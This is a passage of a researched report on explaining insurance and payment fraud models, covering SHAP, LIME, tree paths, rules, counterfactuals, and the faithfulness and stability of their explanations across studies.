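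Next, the software weights each artificial claim by its closeness to the real one, using the formula e^(−k/(2ν²)), where k is the number of features that fall in a different bin from the real claim's and ν is a setting called the kernel width. A claim that matches the real one in every bin has a weight of 1. Finally, the software fits a linear model to the weighted scores, and the model's coefficients are the explanation. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first select a fixed number of features, K, with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero.

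Suppose LIME generates the four combinations in the bicycle example equally often. With two features, the default width is about 1.22, and the coefficients are 0.22 for the late report and 0.20 for the missing police report. Because the linear model has no term for the interaction, the coefficients add up to about 0.42 instead of 0.38, and the model gives the customer's claim a score of about 0.37 instead of 0.40.

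At a width of 0.5, the coefficients rise to 0.28 and 0.26. As the width shrinks further, they approach 0.30 and 0.28, the amounts the score would fall if the customer's claim lacked one of the signs. With a very large width, they become 0.20 and 0.18, the same as the Shapley values, though this match only holds with two features.

The user therefore has to choose the kernel width, the number of bins, the number of artificial claims and K, or accept defaults that weren't chosen for insurance claims. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that at some kernel widths a feature's coefficient can cancel out to zero. If a bin boundary is at 14 days, delays of 15 and 60 days get the same explanation, apart from random variation, while delays of 13 and 15 days can get very different ones.

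LIME draws each feature separately, so it can create impossible claims, as shuffling does. The artificial claims are random, so two runs on the same claim can produce different explanations.

LIME and SHAP are closely related. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if the analyst replaces the closeness weights with (M − 1)/[C(M, s) × s × (M − s)], where s is the number of the claim's features that the artificial claim keeps, and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s of the claim's M features. This method, called Kernel SHAP, works for any model. It gives every feature a number, whereas LIME can limit its explanation to the K features it selected.

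### Paths through a forest

A tree model allows a simpler method, which follows the claim from the top of each tree to the bottom. Palczewska, Palczewski and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method*, and the Python package *treeinterpreter* implements it. At each split, the method calculates the change in the share of fraud among the training claims and credits it to the feature that the split uses. It adds up the changes along the path and averages them over the trees. The claim's score is the average fraud rate at the top of the trees plus all the feature contributions.

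Suppose a tree splits the bicycle claims by reporting delay first, and its training claims have the same mix as the background data above. The score along the customer's path goes from 0.05 to 0.176 and then to 0.40, so the late report contributes 0.126 and the missing police report 0.224. If the tree splits by police report first, the score goes from 0.05 to 0.13 and then to 0.40, so the missing police report contributes 0.08 and the late report 0.27. Both trees give every claim the same score, but a different sign makes the larger contribution in each.

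Lundberg and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper that the method is the SHAP calculation with one order of the features instead of all of them. If half the trees in a forest used each order, the averages would be 0.198 and 0.152, exactly the SHAP values. Real forests mix the orders less evenly, and features near the top of the trees tend to get too little credit. Since TreeSHAP is also fast, the main advantage of following paths is that the calculation is easy to understand.

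### Rules and counterfactuals

An explanation can also give a rule that states a condition leading to the flag, instead of dividing up the score. Collaris, Vink and van Wijk (2018) developed such rules for Achmea, a large Dutch insurer, and describe them in *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*. Achmea's fraud model for sick leave insurance combined 100 random forests of 500 trees each.

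The method generates artificial cases close to the one under review and labels them with the model. It then writes the real case's path through each tree in the forest as a rule, such as "delay over 14 days, no police report, amount over €500". It removes conditions one by one, as long as the rule still predicts the labels of the artificial cases nearly as well. After deleting duplicates, it trains another forest with the rules as inputs and keeps those most useful for that forest's predictions.

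For the bicycle claim, the rule would be "if a claim was reported late and has no police report, it is flagged". Both conditions are necessary, because a claim with only one of these signs scores below 0.30. The rule therefore shows the interaction missing from the attributions, but not how far the score is above the threshold.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the claim that would have prevented the flag. The bicycle claim has two such explanations, since either a police report or reporting the theft on time would have prevented the flag. Counterfactual explanations depend on the threshold. If the insurer flagged claims with scores of 0.11 or higher, a police report would no longer be enough, since it would only lower the score to 0.12, but reporting on time would still be enough, since it would lower the score to 0.10. The attributions would be the same under both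 thresholds.

When a claim has many features, there are countless possible changes to search. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022), in *NICE*, look for counterfactuals that change few features by small amounts and result in a realistic case. Applied to fraud, their algorithm would find the most similar past claim that the model correctly left unflagged and copy its values into the flagged claim, one feature at a time, until the model no longer flags it. In tests on 40 data sets, more realistic counterfactuals required more or larger changes.

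Brughmans and colleagues suggest that customs officers could use counterfactuals to see which kind of fraud to look for, such as when the flag depends on the country of origin or the weight of the goods. A claim handler could use them to decide what to request. The bicycle owner may still be able to send a police report, but he can't change the date he reported the theft. A counterfactual describes only what would change the model's output, so a police report would remove the flag even if he had invented the theft.

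### How the result reaches a claim handler

A bar chart usually shows the attributions, with one colour for features that raise the score and another for those that lower it. The bicycle claim would have two bars of almost equal length. Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions mean little without the assumptions behind them, and propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. A handler doesn't need all ten items, but the chart should at least show what the claim is compared with and whether the bars are in percentage points.

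Collaris and colleagues built two dashboards for Achmea's fraud team. One listed each feature's value and contribution, with curves showing how the score would change if that value changed. The other showed rules as a flow diagram, with a measure of how well they matched the model. Five fraud experts preferred the rules, which they found clear and concise. They found the curves less useful. Most were almost flat because the model relied on many features in combination.

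Reason codes are a shorter form of explanation. The insurer writes a standard phrase for each feature, such as "late notification" or "no police report", and the software displays the phrases for the features with the largest positive attributions. The Fair Credit Reporting Act similarly requires American lenders to give specific reasons for what lowered a person's credit score, as Brughmans and colleagues note. Staff can check a fixed list of phrases in advance. But the codes omit the attribution values, so a feature that added 0.20 to the score looks the same as one that added 0.02.

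A short sentence can keep more of the information: "The customer reported the theft after 21 days; the average is five." A counterfactual sentence can also suggest a next step: "With a police report, this claim would fall below the threshold." Software can produce these sentences from templates, which keeps the wording predictable.

Language models can write freer explanations that combine attributions with other evidence. This creates a new risk that the text will include reasons no attribution supports. Given the two numbers for the bicycle claim, a language model might write that the pattern is "typical of staged thefts", although neither number is evidence of that.

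Sharma (2026) tested this kind of narrative on simulated mobile payments in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*. An agent built on the language model Llama 3.3 70B investigated 60 payments that a fraud classifier had given middling scores. Half of them were fraudulent. The agent could look up the payment's details, the classifier's score with the five largest SHAP values, the links between accounts, and the most similar known cases. It then had to give a verdict and a written rationale.

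The agent was right in 39 of the 60 cases, while flagging every claim the classifier scored at 0.5 or higher would have been right in 43. The agent departed from the classifier's decision eight times and was wrong in six of them, often with a coherent rationale, so a coherent rationale doesn't guarantee a correct decision. Llama 3.3 is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which might reach better verdicts.

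In one case, the classifier gave a fraudulent payment a score of 0.677, and the two largest SHAP values both pointed towards fraud. In its rationale, the agent described the score as the strongest evidence, but concluded that the payment was honest because it resembled a known honest payment more closely than any known fraud.

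## What have these methods found in insurance fraud models?

The most detailed published rankings of fraud predictors come from motor insurance. Who was at fault in the accident and how much the policy covers repeatedly rank near the top. The rankings otherwise differ, and many rest on old or artificial data because insurers have little reason to share their claims data with researchers.

### Fraud indicators before SHAP

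Researchers were ranking signs of fraud long before SHAP existed. According to *Insurance fraud* (Derrig, 2002), some of the first systematic studies of motor claims took place in Massachusetts. R Documentation's *Fraudulent Automobile Insurance Claims Data* describes the data from one of them, which cover 127 claims from car accidents in 1989. Four independent claims adjusters examined each claim and reached a consensus on whether it was fraudulent. In 1993 Derrig and Weisberg picked out ten yes-or-no indicators about the accident, the claimant or the injury. Since the labels were the adjusters' opinions, the indicators show what made experienced people suspicious, which may differ from what fraudsters do.

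A later method, PRIDIT, needs no labels. As Óskarsdóttir, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) describe in *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance*, it first turns each answer on a claim into a number that reflects how abnormal the answer is among all claims. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most, then combines these numbers into one suspicion score. The weights in that score amount to an early ranking of features. But an indicator can get a large weight just because it tends to occur with other indicators, whether or not the claims are fraudulent.

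### The file of 15,420 motor claims

Many newer studies use the same public file of 15,420 American car insurance claims, of which 923 (6%) are labelled as fraud. Its origin is unclear. Laine (2026), in *Insurance Fraud Detection Using Supervised Machine Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Oracle first published it and that the accidents happened between 1994 and 1996. *Bagging Vs. Boosting in Ensemble Machine Learning* (2024) credits the makers of the Angoss KnowledgeSeeker software. Khan, Olivia and Shetty (2025), in *A Machine Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approach for Insurance Fraud Classification*, use a file with almost the same columns, plus one for claim size, and say that the analytics company EXL Service supplied it in 2020. This file may be a later version of the same data, in which case readers could easily mistake claims from the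 1990s for recent ones.

Laine trained four models on 80% of the claims and tested them on the rest, which included about 185 frauds. XGBoost did best, with an AUC of 0.86 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.27. At the threshold Laine chose, it caught 97 frauds but also flagged roughly 300 honest claims, a precision of 24%. Logistic regression caught 139 frauds but flagged around 800 honest claims.

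In Laine's SHAP ranking of the XGBoost model, fault came first, the type of cover second and the month of the accident third. The score tended to rise when the policyholder was at fault and fall when someone else was. *Bagging Vs. Boosting in Ensemble Machine Learning* found the same direction for fault with a different gradient boosting model. Cover may matter because a more generous policy pays out more, giving a fraudster more to gain. The month is harder to explain. Fraud rates ranged from 3.8% in November to 7.5% in March and August, with no clear pattern in between. With about 1,300 claims in an average month, chance alone would rarely produce such a wide gap, but the cause could be specific to this insurer in those three years, such as how busy its investigators were.

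Even in combination, the leading features are weak evidence of fraud. Laine searched for combinations of values that often occur with fraud, after removing honest claims until half the data were fraudulent. The best rule described a man with the most comprehensive cover who was at fault, had filed no police report and had added no supplementary items to the claim. In the balanced data, 78% of claims that fit this rule were fraudulent. With the honest claims restored, the figure falls to about 19%.

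### Disagreements between rankings

The table shows the leading features that Laine and Khan and colleagues name for different models and explanation methods. ELI5 is a Python library for inspecting models.

| Study | Model | Method | Leading features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laine | XGBoost | SHAP | Fault, type of cover, month |
| Khan and colleagues | Stacked ensemble | SHAP | Fault, type of cover, vehicle age |
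| Khan and colleagues | XGBoost | ELI5 | Deductible, fault, policyholder's age |
| Khan and colleagues | XGBoost | Feature importance | Fault, policyholder's age, vehicle category |
| Khan and colleagues | CatBoost | Feature importance | Fault, vehicle category, year |
| Khan and colleagues | Decision tree | Feature importance | Policyholder's age, fault |
| Khan and colleagues | Random forest | Feature importance | Policyholder's age, vehicle age |
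| Khan and colleagues | LightGBM | Feature importance | Vehicle age, policyholder's age, supplementary items |
| Khan and colleagues | AdaBoost | Feature importance | Deductible, policy type, vehicle age |

Fault appears in six of the nine rankings, but not in those for random forest, LightGBM and AdaBoost. The two XGBoost rankings by Khan and colleagues also differ on the deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays, even though they explain the same type of model on the same data.

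Some of the differences come from choices made before training. Khan and colleagues removed the month and the car's make as irrelevant, so neither could appear in their rankings, while Laine ranked them third and fifth. The importance measure may also explain some of the differences. Strobl and colleagues showed that gain importance favours features with many values, and vehicle age has eight values while fault has only two. If Khan and colleagues used a measure of this kind, that would help to explain why vehicle age ranks so high in several of the tree models.

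How an analyst encodes a feature also affects how important it appears. Laine gave each make of car its own yes-or-no column, and no single make stood out. Make ranked fifth only after Laine added up the columns' average absolute SHAP values. This sum can overstate the importance of a feature with many columns, because small SHAP values with opposite signs no longer cancel. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives a similar example from lending, in which an applicant's age looks less important once the analyst groups ages into bands, although the classifier is the same. The paper warns that a company could do this deliberately to hide the role of age.

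There is less evidence on resampling, which changes the mix of fraudulent and honest claims in the training data. *Bagging Vs. Boosting in Ensemble Machine Learning* compared 11 resampling methods and found that several, including the popular SMOTE, which creates artificial frauds, made gradient boosting perform worse. But it explained only the final model, so we can't tell whether the feature ranking would have changed with the resampling method. Fault pushed the score in the same direction in that model as in Laine's, which gave frauds extra weight instead of resampling.

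SHAP and LIME also gave different explanations of Laine's XGBoost model. LIME often listed the lack of a witness or a police report among the main reasons for a high score, while SHAP gave both little importance. Only 0.6% of the claims had a witness and 2.8% a police report, and Laine concludes that LIME misrepresented the model. The two methods may instead have measured different things. If the model adds 0.20 to the score of any claim without a witness, LIME measures roughly that 0.20, the difference from a claim that has one. SHAP measures the difference from the average claim, which is 0.20 × 0.006, or about 0.001. The SHAP value is more useful to an investigator, who learns little from a reason that applies to nearly every claim. The LIME value would matter more to a claimant who could still find a witness.

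People can also misread the output. Khan and colleagues report a LIME weight of −0.61 for fault and take it to mean that claims look honest when the claimant is to blame, the opposite of what the other two studies found. The same −0.61 appears for two different claims, and another "weight" is 4.83, implausibly large for a score that can't exceed 1. These numbers are probably standardised feature values, which LIME's charts print beside the weights. Khan and colleagues also interpret "year" as the car's model year, but in Laine's file it is the year of the accident.

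### What the file can tell insurers now

The claims are about thirty years old and come from one company. Nobody has documented how the insurer decided which of them were fraudulent, and some undetected frauds are probably labelled "honest". The file also has no claim descriptions or photographs, and Laine's version lacks the amount claimed. Laine suspects the data doesn't contain enough information to separate fraudulent claims from honest ones much better than XGBoost did.

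Another problem is that claims are usually split at random for testing. Laine did this, so the model was trained and tested on claims from all three years, but an insurer has to predict next year's fraud from last year's. Bright's student project, *STAT 444/CM 464 Final Project*, came closer by using 6,142 records from 1994 to predict fraud among 9,278 from 1995 and 1996, though this doesn't measure how well the model would work in the decades since. The file is useful for teaching and for comparing methods, and its rankings can suggest features to examine, but an insurer has to check whether fault or cover still matters in its own recent claims.

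### Chess players in a file of 1,000 claims

Another popular public dataset has 1,000 motor claims, about a quarter of them fraudulent, which is a far higher share than insurers usually see. Two personal projects, *Insurance Fraud Detection Model* and *Insurance Fraud Detection (Python + Scikit-Learn + XGBoost + SHAP)*, used SHAP to explain XGBoost or similar models trained on it. In both, incident severity had the most influence, with major damage and total losses raising the fraud score. The policyholder's hobbies also ranked high, and chess and cross-fit raised the score.

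Severity is a plausible driver of fraud, since a larger loss brings a larger payment. It is much harder to see why chess players would cheat their insurers more than other people do. *Insurance Fraud Detection Model* describes the data as synthetic, but descriptions of the file differ on whether the claims are real. If they are artificial, the program that generated them may have linked hobbies to fraud by accident or by design.

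Small samples can also produce such links. Suppose 1,000 claims, a quarter of them fraudulent, are spread evenly over 20 hobbies. Each hobby then has 50 claims and should have 12 or 13 frauds. Even if hobbies have nothing to do with fraud, the hobby with the most frauds will typically have about 18, a fraud rate of 36%. A flexible model can learn this difference as if it were real.

SHAP may describe such a model accurately, since the model does raise the scores of chess players. The attribution is a good reason to question the data before anyone uses the model on customers. Overfitting is also a danger with so few claims. *Fraud Detection in Auto Insurance Claims Using Advanced Machine Learning Models*, a student paper, trained a random forest on a Kaggle file of 700 records, a quarter of them fraudulent. The forest's accuracy fell from 82.7% in training to 52.3% in validation, when labeling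 every claim legitimate would have been about 75% accurate.

### Networks of claimants, garages and brokers

Óskarsdóttir and colleagues had much better data, a couple of million claims from one insurer over six years. Three of the researchers worked at the Belgian company AG Insurance. They built a network that links each claim to the policyholders, brokers, damage experts and garages involved in it. Two claims are close together if, for example, the same garage repaired both cars.

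They then let suspicion spread through the network with an algorithm called BiRank. Each claim gets a score from the people and companies attached to it, and they get theirs from their claims. In matrix form, the claims' scores c and the parties' scores p satisfy

c = αSp + (1 − α)c⁰ and p = Sᵀc.

Here c⁰ marks the known frauds, S holds the strength of each link, and α sets how much weight the network gets (0.85 in the worked example). S also scales down links to parties with many claims. Without this scaling, a few frauds among a broker's 20,000 claims could cast suspicion on all of them.

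The researchers predicted whether the insurer had investigated a claim and whether it had confirmed fraud. The table shows how logistic regression performed on held-back claims. The last column gives the share of confirmed frauds among the highest-scoring tenth of claims.

| Features | AUC, investigated | AUC, confirmed fraud | Frauds in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and policyholder | 0.691 | 0.662 | 21% |
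| Network scores | 0.634 | 0.660 | 28% |
| Neighbouring claims | 0.681 | 0.719 | 33% |
| All | 0.725 | 0.792 | 38% |

The leading features also differed. In random forests with all the features, the amount, the reporting delay and whether the police had come were among the best predictors of an investigation. The claim's network score and the number of parties involved were more important for predicting confirmed fraud. A model trained on past referrals would therefore learn mostly what makes claim handlers suspicious, and its explanations would reflect those handlers' habits.

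The labels for confirmed fraud have a similar problem. The insurer investigated fewer than 1% of claims a year and confirmed fraud in fewer than half of those, and the researchers counted all the uninvestigated claims as not fraudulent. One of the insurer's existing rules flagged claims that shared a party with a known fraud. Investigators were therefore more likely to find fraud in claims linked to earlier fraud, which could make the network look more important than it is. This bias probably doesn't fully explain the network's importance, because adding the network improved the prediction of fraud much more than the prediction of investigations.

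In the logistic regressions without network features, a longer reporting delay made both an investigation and confirmed fraud less likely, contrary to the common assumption that late reporting is suspicious. Once the researchers added the network features, the delay dropped out of the fraud model. They warn that correlated features make individual coefficients hard to interpret, but an insurer that treats late reporting as suspicious should at least check that assumption against its own claims.

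### Health and other lines

There is less evidence for health insurance, where the suspects are often care providers who bill for treatment they never gave. In *Explainable AI in fraud detection*, Zitouni, Postema and colleagues (2022) describe a study by the consulting firm Milliman of a fraud model for a Dutch health insurer, but they do not rank the model's features. They note that SHAP explains why the model flagged a claim, so a false positive and a real fraud are likely to get similar explanations.

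Zitouni and colleagues train a second model only on flagged claims, labeled by whether the flag was right. They then use SHAP to explain why the second model predicts that a flag is wrong. They expect this to save investigators time but report no measurements. They also trained the second model on claims used to train the first, and a model's mistakes on its training data can differ from its mistakes on new claims.

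Khan and colleagues summarise work on Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, in which John and colleagues used ensembles of trees to select 82 features and found that CatBoost and XGBoost performed best. The summary doesn't list the most important features. *Bagging Vs. Boosting in Ensemble Machine Learning* mentions a study of property insurance that measured each feature's influence, but doesn't report the results. In sick leave insurance, Achmea's staff received explanations of individual cases, which can't replace a ranking of features across all claims.

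### Explanations as a debugging tool

Rankings are more useful for finding faults in a model than for discovering what causes fraud. One common fault is leakage, where a feature contains information that the insurer won't have when it scores a new claim. The LightGBM model of Khan and colleagues relied heavily on the number of supplementary items, which are repairs missing from the first estimate. If the insurer scores claims on arrival, it can't know this number yet. The high ranking is therefore a reason to check when the number was recorded, though it doesn't prove that there is a leak.

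Óskarsdóttir and colleagues had to prevent a similar leak. BiRank spreads suspicion from known frauds and gives those frauds high scores. If the classifier had been trained on the same claims, the network score would have looked like an excellent predictor because it already reflected their fraud labels. The researchers therefore spread suspicion only from frauds in the first five years and trained and tested the classifier on claims from the sixth.

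Some leaks don't show up in a feature ranking. *Bagging Vs. Boosting in Ensemble Machine Learning* selected features using the whole data set, including the claims it later used for testing. Its best model's AUC of 0.895, compared with Laine's 0.86, may therefore be too optimistic. A SHAP plot would look normal because no single column causes the leak.

Local explanations can expose bad values in the data. In the 15,420-claim file, 320 drivers have an age of zero, which stands for a missing value. Laine replaced the zeros with the median age before training. Without this step, a plot of SHAP values against age could show these drivers as a separate cluster at zero.

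Explaining a model's mistakes can also reveal what data it lacks. Laine examined a false positive in which most features indicated an honest claim, but comprehensive cover and the policyholder's fault outweighed them. Many other false positives had the same pattern. An investigator would know that plenty of honest drivers buy comprehensive cover and cause accidents, and could suggest recording other details, such as the amount claimed.

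Finally, a ranking or a chart can suggest a hypothesis. Laine noticed a higher fraud rate for brand-new cars and wondered whether organised groups were behind it. The insurer could test this on later claims, or check whether the suspicious cases share garages or claimants. The 1990s claims can't confirm it, because the idea came from them.

### Trust without a test

Researchers often present explanations as a way to build trust, but few check whether explanations make people trust the model more, or whether people should. Khan and colleagues call explainable AI crucial for trustworthy insurance operations, but they tested models and explanation tools, not people. *Bagging Vs. Boosting in Ensemble Machine Learning* leaves measuring trust to future research. Laine is more careful and says the thesis doesn't show whether the explanations help claim handlers.

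*Explainable AI in Insider Financial Fraud Detection Models* (Ofori, Brown-Acquaye and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 107 studies of explainable fraud detection, few of which used insurance data, and found that these studies also tend to neglect the quality of the explanations. Accuracy was a measure in 48 of them and AUC in 45.

In a banking study, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026), five potential users, all professionals with experience in audit and compliance, rated SHAP explanations of 20 flagged transactions. They said the attributions gave them wording for their audit findings. This helps people who have to write reports, but the wording can justify a wrong finding just as well as a correct one.

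## Do the explanations describe the model correctly?

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes, even if the model is wrong about the claim. Common sense is a poor test of faithfulness, because an explanation that looks sensible can misdescribe the model. In one claim from the file of 15,420 motor claims, Laine found that the driver's age of 20 lowered the fraud score, although drivers aged 20 or younger have a higher fraud rate than others. That explanation could still be faithful, because the model may have learned that youth indicates a lower chance of fraud in combination with the claim's other features.

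### Tests of faithfulness

No one knows the correct explanation for a forest of several hundred trees, so researchers test explanations indirectly. One way is to explain a model simple enough to read. Psychoula and colleagues treated the weights of a logistic regression for payment fraud as the truth. LIME's explanation included seven of the model's ten most important features, and SHAP's included eight. However, the researchers compared explanations of a single payment with weights for the whole model. A feature with a large weight contributes nothing to a payment's score if its value for that payment is average, so some of the mismatches may not be errors.

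A deletion test works for any model. To measure what researchers call comprehensiveness, the analyst removes the features that the explanation ranks highest and records how far the score or the model's performance falls. The reverse test, sufficiency, keeps only those features. The bicycle claim scored 0.40, of which SHAP attributed 0.20 to the late report and 0.18 to the missing police report. Replacing the late report with a prompt one lowers the score by 0.30, while adding a police report lowers it by 0.28, so the test confirms SHAP's order. When the late report is the only warning sign kept, the score is 0.12, just 0.10 above that of a claim with neither sign. The late report seems to matter more in the first test because much of its effect comes from its interaction with the missing police report.

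In *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, Uddin and Aziz (2026) ran both tests on payment fraud models. Removing the five features that SHAP ranked highest cut the AUC of XGBoost by 0.19, and removing 15 cut it by 0.29, which suggests that SHAP found features the model relies on. The sufficiency results are harder to interpret. With five features, the sufficiency figure for an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, was 0.49, which Uddin and Aziz call close to chance, but the figure for XGBoost, whose explanations they recommend, was 0.50. Removing five features also hurt the LSTM's performance far more than removing ten, and one of the LSTM's sufficiency figures is negative, which an AUC can't be.

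Deletion can also mislead, because a payment without its most important fields may be unlike anything in the training data. Performance can then fall partly because the model is scoring unfamiliar cases.

With LIME, an analyst can also check how well the linear model reproduces the original model's scores near the case being explained. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) explained a random forest's income predictions for 120 people. The linear model typically accounted for only 55% of the variation in the forest's scores near each person, or 62% with LIME's default bins.

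SHAP always passes the comparable check because its attributions are constructed to add up to the difference between the score and the average score. They would still add up if the software swapped the attributions of two features, so a correct total doesn't show that each attribution is right.

Finally, an analyst can run the explanation software twice on the same claim with the same settings. If the two explanations clearly differ, at least one is inaccurate. But agreement doesn't prove that either is accurate, because software that always gave all the credit to the postcode would also produce the same explanation each time, even if the model relied on other features.

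### Two features that always agree

When features are correlated, interventional and conditional SHAP can give different answers that are both correct. Suppose a model gives every claim a score of 0.02 and adds 0.38 if the claimant reported late, as one in ten does. The insurer also records whether the repair invoice came late, which is true of exactly the claims that were reported late, but the model doesn't use this feature.

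The average score is 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.38 = 0.058. A late claim scores 0.40, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.342 among the claim's features. The table shows the average score when only some of those features are known.

| Known features | Link between features broken | Link kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Late report | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Late invoice | 0.058 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.40 |

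When interventional SHAP leaves out the reporting delay, it fills in values from random background claims, ignoring the link between the delay and the invoice. Adding the invoice therefore doesn't change the average prediction, whether it is added before or after the delay, and the late report gets the whole 0.342.

Conditional SHAP keeps the link between the two features, so the late invoice alone raises the expected score to 0.40. Whichever feature enters first is credited with 0.342 and the other with 0, so each averages 0.171.

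The interventional answer shows which inputs the model uses. Invoice dates are not among them, because no score would change if the insurer deleted them all. A colleague who sees only the late invoice can still predict a score of 0.40, and the conditional answer shows what each fact reveals about the score in this way. Patel cites earlier work that describes this as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data".

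A reader who mistakes one answer for the other will be misled. For example, an insurer might see the invoice's value of 0.171 and wrongly conclude that the model uses invoices. The same mistake can happen with a feature that stands in for ethnicity.

The interventional answer relies on claims that could not exist, because it breaks the link between the invoice and the reporting delay. When the software combines the late invoice with background delays, nine in ten of the resulting claims have a late invoice and a prompt report. Permutation importance also creates impossible claims. Shuffling the reporting delay among 10,000 claims makes about 900 late reports prompt and about 900 prompt reports late, so about 1,800 claims have a combination that never occurs.

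These impossible claims do no harm in the example, because the model ignores the invoice. But training doesn't correct a model's behaviour on cases that never occur. Suppose a second model gives every real claim the same score as before. It also gives 0.40 to a late report with a prompt invoice, but 0.90 to a prompt report with a late invoice. Interventional SHAP now credits the invoice with 0.396 and the late report with −0.054. The late report seems to lower the score, although every late claim the insurer has received scored higher than every prompt one. The attribution describes the formula correctly, but it reflects scores for claims that never occur. Work cited by Patel shows that a model's owner can exploit scores like these to make explanations misleading.

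### Changes from run to run

LIME's explanations vary because it generates artificial cases at random. Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) write in *Locally Invariant Explanations* that the result also depends on how many cases LIME generates and how it fits its linear model. Generating more cases reduces the random variation but takes more computation.

Patel measured the noise by generating explanations for the same 120 people several times. The feature rankings from two LIME runs typically had a correlation of 0.944, where 1 means identical rankings, and those from two Kernel SHAP runs had a correlation of 0.997. With either method, the three most important features were usually the same in both runs. Kernel SHAP may have been more consistent partly because it scored about 60,000 artificial cases per explanation, while LIME scored only 5,000.

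A change in the sign of a feature's attribution is worse than a change in its rank, because evidence of fraud becomes evidence against it. Dhurandhar and colleagues propose unidirectionality, which measures how consistently a feature's attributions have the same sign across runs. If ten runs give a feature eight positive attributions and two negative ones, its unidirectionality is |8 − 2|/10 = 0.6. The value for the whole explanation is the average over all features.

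Kernel SHAP's results also depend on which background cases the analyst draws. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) explained one neural network 20 times, each time with a different random sample of 50 background cases from a data set on breast tumours. They call a pair of features unstable if more than 10% of the rankings reverse its usual order. Of the 435 pairs, 11% were unstable with samples of 50 cases and 4% with samples of 200.

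Uddin and Aziz tested whether a model's global feature ranking depends on which payments the analyst explains. They drew 30 samples of 200 payments and compared the SHAP rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if they don't agree at all. It was 0.99 for XGBoost with TreeSHAP but only 0.50 for the LSTM with DeepExplainer, an approximate version of SHAP for neural networks. The models weren't retrained between samples, so the 0.99 doesn't show that a retrained XGBoost model would produce the same ranking.

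### Resampling and the coding of features

Data scientists often add artificial fraud cases to the training data because real ones are rare. If they also draw SHAP's background cases from this augmented data, the reference score changes. Suppose late claims make up 40% of the resampled data instead of 10%. The average score in the invoice example rises from 0.058 to 0.172, and the interventional credit for the late report falls from 0.342 to 0.228, although neither the model nor the claim has changed.

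Uddin and Aziz cite Zafar and Wu's warning that resampling before splitting the data for testing distorts the background in this way. Uddin and Aziz therefore resampled only the training data, but they didn't measure how much difference this made. An insurer can avoid the problem by drawing the background from its original claims.

The way a feature is coded can also change its explanation, even if the model is fixed. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* reports that grouping ages into bands moved age by as much as 20 places in the SHAP feature rankings for individual people. Where age had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places.

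Patel found a milder effect with a different model. Grouping ages into three equally wide bands changed the SHAP value of age 59 times as much as rerunning the software did. But the feature rankings before and after grouping typically had a correlation of at least 0.979, and the top three features usually stayed the same. The two results are compatible, since one gives the largest shifts and the other the typical ones. Grouping would make little difference to someone who reads only the top three reasons, but it would change the number a customer is given for how much her age mattered.

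Patel also shows that such a change need not be an error. Everyone aged 41 or younger fell into the first band, and the forest received their age as 29. Kernel SHAP then gives exactly the result it would give for the original model if every age, including those in the background data, were replaced by the middle of its band. The new attribution is therefore correct for a slightly different person, whose age is the middle of the band.

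An older simulation suggests that how categories are coded can even reverse the sign of an attribution. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) used a linear model with known Shapley values and recoded its one categorical feature in two common ways. In its example, the sign of the attributions depended on the coding and often differed from the true sign. Insurance data contain many categorical features, such as make of car and type of cover.

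### Retrained models

An insurer that retrains its model may get different explanations even if the model's accuracy stays the same. Boosted trees are prone to this when two features carry similar information. An early tree splits on one of them, perhaps because of its random sample of claims, and captures most of the information they share, so the other feature adds little in later trees. With a different random seed, the other feature can get most of the importance instead. Random forests spread importance more evenly between the two because each tree trains independently.

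Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public data sets and ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value. In 52 of the data sets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features was unstable. One such pair is enough for a data set to count, so this doesn't mean that most of a typical ranking is unreliable. Data sets with more features have more pairs that could be unstable. The share of data sets with an unstable pair was 35% among those with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

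Some of the instability in the other experiments came from changes in the test cases. In the tumour data, 37% of pairs were unstable when both the models and the test cases varied, compared with 23% when only the models varied.

Rare outcomes seem to make rankings less stable. Caraker and colleagues simulated ten features in two correlated groups. When both classes were equally common, 7 of the 20 feature pairs within the groups were unstable, and when one class was five times as common as the other, all 20 were. They conclude that instability is essentially universal in fraud detection, but that claim is too strong to base on simulated data.

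Their own results also include a counterexample. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an American lender, three pairs of features were correlated but none had unstable rankings, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. Rankings become unstable when features are both correlated and about equally important.

In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five related income features, the main reason for rejection changed for 43% of rejected applicants depending on which of 25 models the lender used. Similarly, an insurer might tell a claimant that her claim was flagged mainly because of a late report, then, after routine retraining, say it was mainly because of a late invoice. Both explanations could correctly describe the model in use at the time. The order of two similar features then depends partly on chance in training and reveals little about fraud.

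Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values over about 25 retrained models, ranking the features by these averages and reporting a tie when the averages can't separate two features. This doesn't always make the ranking stable enough. For the least stable pair of features in the tumour data, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate of reversals from 45% to 30%. The average also describes what models of this type tend to use, so it may be wrong about the particular model that scored a claim.

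### Disagreement between methods

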